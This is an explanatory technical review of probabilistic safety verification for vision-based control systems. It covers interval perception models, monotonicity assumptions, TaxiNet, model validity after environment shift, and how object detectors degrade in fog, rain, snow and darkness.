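They then simulated the tanks 500 times for 50 steps, starting from levels between 40 and 60. A tank ran dry or overflowed in 74 runs. At every step, a monitor looked up the model's safety probability for the current state. One version of the monitor used the true water levels instead of the sensor's estimates, so its errors come from the model, not from sensing at that moment.

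Cleaveland and colleagues grouped the estimates into ten ranges and compared each range with the share of cases in which the tanks stayed safe. The version that used true water levels was conservative in every range with at least 50 estimates. Averaged over all estimates, the gap between predicted and observed safety was 1.3 percentage points, of which overconfident estimates contributed 0.5 points.

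The untrimmed model was therefore mostly conservative, as the second relation above requires, but its margin was small. In the tank model that could be enumerated, trimming had raised the minimum by 4.2 percentage points, which is more than that margin. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in cell width and in how they process sensor readings. Most of the estimates in the later experiment also came from tanks in little danger, where estimates have little room to err in either direction. Still, the comparison suggests that trimming a fine-grained model is riskier than the braking results alone indicate.

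Cleaveland and colleagues did not use trimming in this experiment. They suggest that their earlier safety orders could reduce the number of model-checking runs in future, and might show which way to adjust uncertain perception probabilities. The second use would help with a weakness in both studies. The perception model estimates only average behaviour, so the combined model is not guaranteed to be conservative.

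### Limits of the two test systems

The experiments show only that trimming saved a lot of time in two simulated systems, each with a short hand-written controller and an order that an engineer could guess from the physics. The car's detector is the only trained network in either system.

The simplicity of the controllers probably helped. If wrong comparisons cluster near braking thresholds, as Cleaveland and colleagues suspect, a rule with only two thresholds should produce few of them. A neural controller may switch actions at many irregular boundaries, even where distance and speed barely change, so more comparisons could be wrong and an engineer would not know where to look for them. The experiments give no way to estimate how many comparisons would be wrong.

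No other group seems to have replicated the experiments, although Cleaveland and colleagues published their code and models. The work is part of Cleaveland's 2024 dissertation, and the later studies of the same two systems come from the same researchers. In 2026, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* still described the use of monotonicity in data-driven safety certification as "much less developed" than its use in control and reachability analysis. Its results cover only monotone dynamics, so they do not test the orders for the braking car or the tanks. In 2025, Cleaveland and colleagues studied the car's perception model, whose probabilities they had previously estimated without a guarantee that the result would be conservative.

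## Measured perception behaviour and the models built from it

The 2022 braking model uses a single estimated detection probability for each group of camera images, and that estimate may be higher than the detector's true rate. In 2025, Cleaveland and colleagues replaced each probability with an interval and proved that the resulting estimate is conservative with high confidence. The proof assumes a limit on how much detection changes with distance, and it covers only the conditions in which they collected the data. In measurements, detectors usually perform worse in fog, rain, snow and darkness, though unevenly.

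### From detection counts to intervals

The method sorts readings taken at known distances into distance bins. Suppose the bin from 30 to 40 m holds 100 readings, and 50 of them are detections. The best estimate of the detection rate is 0.5, but a true rate of 0.45 could easily produce the same count. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, which at 95% confidence runs from 0.398 to 0.602. The probability of 50 or more detections would be 2.5% if the true rate were 0.398, and the probability of 50 or fewer would be 2.5% if it were 0.602. The interval is based on the exact binomial distribution, so for independent readings it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

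A model with 20 such bins would still contain one wrong interval on average. To have 95% confidence in all the intervals, the method divides the permitted error of 0.05 among the bins, 0.0025 each. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is then at most 20 × 0.0025, or 5%, even if the errors are related. The interval in the example widens to about 0.35–0.65.

This interval covers only the average rate in the bin, and the car may take its decisive reading at 39 m, where detection is worse than average. The last step estimates how much the rate changes within the bin. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of distance, to all the data and widens the interval at both ends by the curve's change across the bin. The artificial detector introduced earlier follows such a curve, which falls from 0.622 at 30 m to 0.378 at 40 m, a drop of 0.245 before rounding. Starting from the simple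 95% interval, this gives

```
lower end:  0.398 − 0.245 = 0.153
upper end:  0.602 + 0.245 = 0.847
```

The full drop is necessary because the readings may cluster at one edge of the bin. If nearly all the readings came from 30 m, their average would be close to the highest rate in the bin, and the lowest rate would be nearly the full drop below that average. If the readings were evenly spread, half the drop would be enough.

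Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer readings. If we split the example bin in two, with 28 detections in 50 readings in the nearer half and 22 in 50 in the further half, the lower ends are 0.29 and 0.18, both higher than 0.153. But a 1 m bin at 35 m with 5 detections in 10 readings has a lower end of 0.16, which loses most of the gain. Dividing the error among more bins also widens the intervals.

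### The guarantee and its conditions

The intervals turn the perception model into an interval Markov decision process, for which a model checker computes the lowest and highest safety probabilities. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true safety probability lies between these two values if two conditions hold. The model of the controller and car must include every possible next cell, and the logistic curve must change across each bin at least as much as the true detection rate does.

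Cleaveland and colleagues report that the condition on the curve largely held in their case studies, and they leave its theoretical study to future work. The procedure does not test the condition. Suppose a detector finds the obstacle 80% of the time between 30 and 40 m, except for one metre where a reflection cuts the rate to 30%. With 1,000 evenly spread readings, about 750 would be detections, giving an interval from 0.72 to 0.78. A logistic curve in one variable only rises or only falls, so it cannot follow the local dip. If the fitted curve drops by 0.10 across the bin, the widened interval runs from 0.62 to 0.88, which excludes the 0.30 rate in that metre.

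The proof also assumes that the chance of a detection depends only on the car's current state. In the paper version of the braking model, the car starting at 26 m crashes in 3.8% of runs if its misses are independent. With the same two detection rates, it crashes in 13% of runs if every run that misses the second reading also missed the first.

Dependence between images also affects the confidence intervals. In the YOLO11 experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 readings from 500 simulated approaches that began about 210 m away, or roughly 4,300 readings for every 5 m of road. At a detection rate of one half, 4,300 independent readings give a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. If all the readings from one approach agreed within a 5 m bin, the readings in that bin would be equivalent to only 500 independent ones, and the interval should be three times as wide.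 The widening for distance may cover the difference, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

### Results with artificial and trained detectors

Both experiments start the car 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The first uses the artificial detector, whose true detection rates are known. The second uses YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator, where the car crashed in 330 of 500 braking runs, which puts the safety probability between 0.30 and 0.38 with 95% confidence. Cleaveland and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones over a range of bin widths and checked whether the computed range contained the simulated safety probability:

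| Perception model | Artificial detector | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals with widening | at every width | at every width |
| Intervals without widening | only at very small widths | only at small widths |
| One estimated rate per bin | much like intervals without widening, but with narrower ranges | at no width |
| Confidence interval of the logistic curve | almost the same result as with the true rates | not at small widths |

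The last row shows that an artificial test can be misleading. Using the fitted curve directly works very well when the detector is designed to follow a logistic curve, but it fails at some widths when the detector is a real network. Widening relies less on the curve because it uses only the size of the change within a bin.

Widening by the full change in the curve gives a wide range of safety probabilities, especially with large bins. Cleaveland and colleagues also tried widening by only a fraction of that change on the artificial detector. At 70%, the range still contained the simulated value. This fits the calculation above, in which evenly spread readings need only half, but 70% may not be enough for another detector.

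### Where monotonicity enters

Because the logistic curve is monotone, its highest and lowest values in a bin are at the edges, so evaluating it at those two points gives the widening. If the true detection rate is monotone too, an engineer can avoid using the curve. Every rate between 30 and 40 m is then at least as high as the average rate between 40 and 50 m, so the lower confidence limit for the further bin is also valid for the nearer one. With 27 detections in 100 readings between 40 and 50 m, that limit is 0.186, slightly better than the 0.153 from the curve, but it assumes that detection never improves with distance.

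A different monotonicity assumption is that the safety probability rises with every detection rate under every scheduler. The verifier then needs only the lower end of each interval, as in the earlier evaluation of a single corner. The lower confidence limits also rise slightly, because all the permitted error can go to the lower side. For 50 detections in 100 readings, the limit rises from 0.398 to 0.414.

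Using only the lower end of a detection-rate interval can overestimate the minimum safety probability. For example, the car with the weak light brake is safe with probability (1 − p) · p, where p is the detection rate. If p is between 0.6 and 0.9, the lower end gives 0.24, but the true minimum is 0.09, at the upper end. The interval method of Cleaveland and colleagues avoids this error by keeping both ends.

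### The TaxiNet model of a taxiing aircraft

A detector that reports only "obstacle" or "no obstacle" can make two kinds of error. TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system, estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway and at what angle it is heading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, group these estimates into five positions and three headings. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings and used the results as transition probabilities. For the heading, the probabilities are:

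| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Straight | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
| Right | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

TaxiNet's position estimates get less accurate towards the edges, especially on the left. It identifies the central position 84% of the time. On the left, accuracy falls to 37% and then to 25% in the outermost position. On the right, it falls to 66% and then to 36%.

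The published model shows what this asymmetry does to safety. An aircraft at the far right that is heading right must turn left immediately, or it either leaves the taxiway or exceeds the permitted angle. If the network estimates the heading as right, the controller always turns left. If the estimate is "straight", the controller turns left only if the network also places the aircraft on the right, which it fails to do 24% of the time. If the estimate is "left", the controller never turns left. The chance of failure in this step is therefore

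```
0.377 × 0.24 + 0.107 = 0.198
```

For an aircraft at the far left and heading left, the only dangerous combination is a heading of "straight" with a central position, which has probability 0.043 × 0.382, or 0.016. The two aircraft are equally far from the centre line, but one is twelve times as likely to fail as the other. An order based on that distance would not reflect this difference.

Accuracy alone does not determine safety here either. A new network might recognise a right heading 60% of the time instead of 52%, but estimate "left" in all other cases. It would be more accurate, but the aircraft at the far right would now fail 40% of the time. To use monotonicity with such a network, a verifier has to specify which wrong answer becomes less likely and which answer replaces it.

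Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check that rejects images on which the network's internal activity matches patterns associated with errors. The check accepted 82% of the images. Accuracy on those images rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position, and the calculated probability of failure fell. However, accuracy in the inner right position dropped from 66% to 63%. When the check rejects an image, the system takes another. The model treats each attempt as independent, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. Images taken moments apart in the same glare would probably be rejected together much more often.

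The basic calculation took less than 0.1 seconds for a 30-step horizon. With confidence intervals added, the tool could not go beyond four steps within two hours. In that calculation, Păsăreanu and colleagues also left out errors that never occurred in the data, which makes the result less cautious than it appears. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but an error rate of 0.0014 is still compatible with that record at 95% confidence.

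### Requirements that do not depend on the network

In a second TaxiNet study, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) first work out, without the measured probabilities, which estimates would keep the aircraft safe, whatever network produces them. They start with a model of the controller and the aircraft in which any estimate is possible, then trace failures back to the estimates that lead to them.

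Three positions and three headings give nine possible estimates. For an aircraft on the right and heading right, three of them are safe: the correct one, "centre and heading right", and "right and heading straight". All three make the controller turn left. A test that accepts only the correct estimate is therefore stricter than safety requires.

The resulting requirement can also serve as a monitor that checks the sequence of estimates during taxiing. The monitor stayed small as the model grew. With 101 positions, the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, while the monitor had 301 and took 82 seconds to compute. To estimate how often it would intervene, Păsăreanu and colleagues combined it with the measured error rates of two networks. For both, the chance of a violation approached 1 as the run got longer, so although the monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe, it will eventually have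 to interrupt the system.

### Checking a model in a new environment

Both TaxiNet studies estimate probabilities from a fixed set of images, and the first states that the images must represent the conditions of use. Such statements are often missing or vague. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems, and found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified and that authors rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks.

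In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure whether a verified model still fits after the environment changes. They first build an interval model from data in the original environment and compute a guaranteed safety probability. Then they collect data in a new environment and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new perception rates lie inside the old intervals.

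For a detector with two outputs, the calculation is short. It begins with the view that every detection rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely and updates this with the new counts. Suppose the old interval is 0.398 to 0.602 and there are 100 readings in the new environment:

| New detections | Probability that the new rate is inside the old interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.02 |

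Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. The verified model guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.584. In four data sets from the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the median probability of a fit across states was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a constant error added to the position estimates, the median was zero. Success fell steadily as that error grew:

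| Added error | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.45 | 50.5% |
| 2.50 | 40.5% |
| 2.60 | 26.3% |
| 2.80 | 9.2% |
| 3.00 | 2.5% |

The full list of ten shifted environments contains no reversal. The results do not cover errors between 0 and 2.45, because Peper and colleagues excluded environments in that range after failing to classify them conclusively. The test therefore shows that the method recognises large shifts, but not how it responds to small ones.

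The median also hides poor fits in individual states. Peper and colleagues chose it so that a few states with little data would not dominate the result, but up to half the states can fit worse than the median. The whole model is valid only if the new rates are inside the intervals in every state. If each of the agent's 576 cells independently had a 99% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fit would be 0.3%.

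The check also rejects environments in which perception has improved. With 90 detections in 100 new readings, the chance that the rate is still below 0.602 is practically zero, so the old model appears invalid. If safety rises with the detection rate, the check instead needs to test only whether the new rate is above the lower end of the old interval. That is almost certain here, so the old safety guarantee remains conservative.

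The second case study includes a neural controller, which makes it unusual among these experiments. A small car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. One network estimates its position from a noisy image, and another chooses the direction of the force on the car. In an illustration with the car at a fixed position, stronger image noise produces larger position errors:

| Strength of image noise | Position error |
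|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 |

Each row comes from a single image, so this is weak evidence of a general trend. With noise of 0.10, Peper and colleagues verified a success probability of 0.9991 from two starting states, both only a few steps from the goal.

Peper and colleagues' model of the car also implicitly relies on monotonicity. To find where the car can go from a cell, the algorithm simulates only the cell's corners. This finds the extreme movements if they occur at corners, as they do when the movement is monotone in each variable. But a neural controller may choose a different action in the middle of the cell, and simulating the corners would miss it. The model covered all the trajectories observed in the experiments, which supports the shortcut for this car but does not prove it valid.

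### Detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

The new environments that matter most for a car are bad weather and night. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime images, then tested them in four other conditions. The results for YOLO11m, a medium-sized version of the detector in the braking study, are:

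| Condition | Mean average precision | Cars found | People found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.682 | 76% | 55% |
| Fog | 0.688 | 76% | 45% |
| Rain | 0.517 | 74% | 42% |
| Snow | 0.516 | 77% | 47% |
| Night | 0.317 | 60% | 36% |

Mean average precision scores a detector on both the objects it finds and its false alarms, over many confidence thresholds, and averages the result over object types. All five detectors scored lowest at night, 50% to 63% below their clear-weather scores. Three of the five scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, but Mahin and colleagues record such gains as a drop of zero, so the gains don't appear in their summary of losses. Faster R-CNN, an older detector that examines candidate regions in a second stage, gained about 7% in fog, calculated from its scores for each object type.

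These reversals do not show that fog helps, because the clear images come from one collection and the others from a second, so the streets, cameras and distances to the objects may differ as well as the weather. Some scores are also uncertain because they are based on few objects. The foggy images contain only 23 buses, whose higher scores helped to offset lower scores for people, and the night images contain only 22 trucks, on which YOLO11m's loss was 91%. The share of people found fell from 55% to 45% in fog. That result is based on 238 people and is more relevant to braking than the average score.

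*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) isolates the effect of fog on a detector of small drones by adding artificial fog to the same images at ten increasing levels of density. Performance falls as the fog thickens, and the lightest fog causes about a third of the total loss. The loss reaches roughly 70% of the total at the third level and more than 90% at the sixth, then barely grows. An engineer who tested only clear air and the densest fog and interpolated linearly would expect just 30% of the loss at the third level, and so would greatly overestimate performance in moderate fog.

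If performance never improves as fog thickens, the result from the densest fog is a valid lower limit on performance in all lighter fog, but with a curve like this it is too pessimistic to be useful. Testing several densities works better, because each result is then the limit only for densities down to the next lighter one tested. Most of the tests should be at low densities, where performance changes fastest.

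*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) also finds that several versions of YOLO11 perform markedly worse in fog, mainly because they miss more drones. False alarms do not rise substantially. This is useful for a perception model because a higher miss rate is easier to relate to safety than a mixture of errors. Defogging software recovers part of the lost performance, particularly in moderate and severe fog.

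The curve also depends on how the detector was trained. In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026), detectors trained for light or moderate fog sometimes matched or outperformed those trained only for very heavy fog. Training for the densest fog therefore may not give the best detector at every density, and a curve measured for one version of a detector may not apply to the next.

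### Detector accuracy and closed-loop safety

A braking system acts on detections above a fixed confidence threshold, while average precision covers many thresholds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that average precision therefore does not directly give the miss rate of a deployed detector. Suppose a detector gives real obstacles a confidence of 0.9 and false detections 0.3 in clear air, and fog halves both values. Every real obstacle still ranks above every false detection, so average precision stays perfect, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector now misses every real obstacle.

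In a real example from the weather results of Mahin and colleagues, Faster R-CNN has a lower mean average precision than YOLO11m in all five conditions, yet it finds more cars and more people in each. At night it finds 69% of cars, compared with 60% for YOLO11m, but only 18% of its car detections are correct. A car with this detector might hit fewer obstacles but brake unnecessarily far more often. Which detector is safer depends on the traffic behind the car and on how the filter and controller treat brief detections.

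A detector can have well-calibrated confidence values and still miss pedestrians. It is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of its detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Calibration error is computed only from the detections a network makes, so missed pedestrians do not affect it. YOLO11m missed the most pedestrians at night, but its calibration error was slightly lower at night (0.014) than on clear days (0.021).

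Turning miss rates into a safety probability requires a model of the whole loop. As a rough illustration, suppose a car gets two useful readings and stops if either succeeds. With YOLO11m's miss rates for cars and independent misses, the car fails to stop in 0.24 × 0.24, or 6%, of runs by day and 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%, at night. A 16-percentage-point fall in the detection rate therefore almost triples the failure rate. If the misses always occur together, the failure rates are 24% by day and 40% at night.

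Weather makes misses occur together, because fog usually lasts for the whole approach. Suppose a detector takes two readings per run, succeeds 90% of the time in clear air and 30% in fog, and half of all runs are foggy. A perception model that pools the data has a detection rate of 60% and predicts that the detector misses on both readings in 16% of runs. The true figure is 25%, the average of 1% in clear air and 49% in fog. The pooled model therefore overestimates safety even though its overall detection rate is correct. Giving fog its own bins avoids this error.
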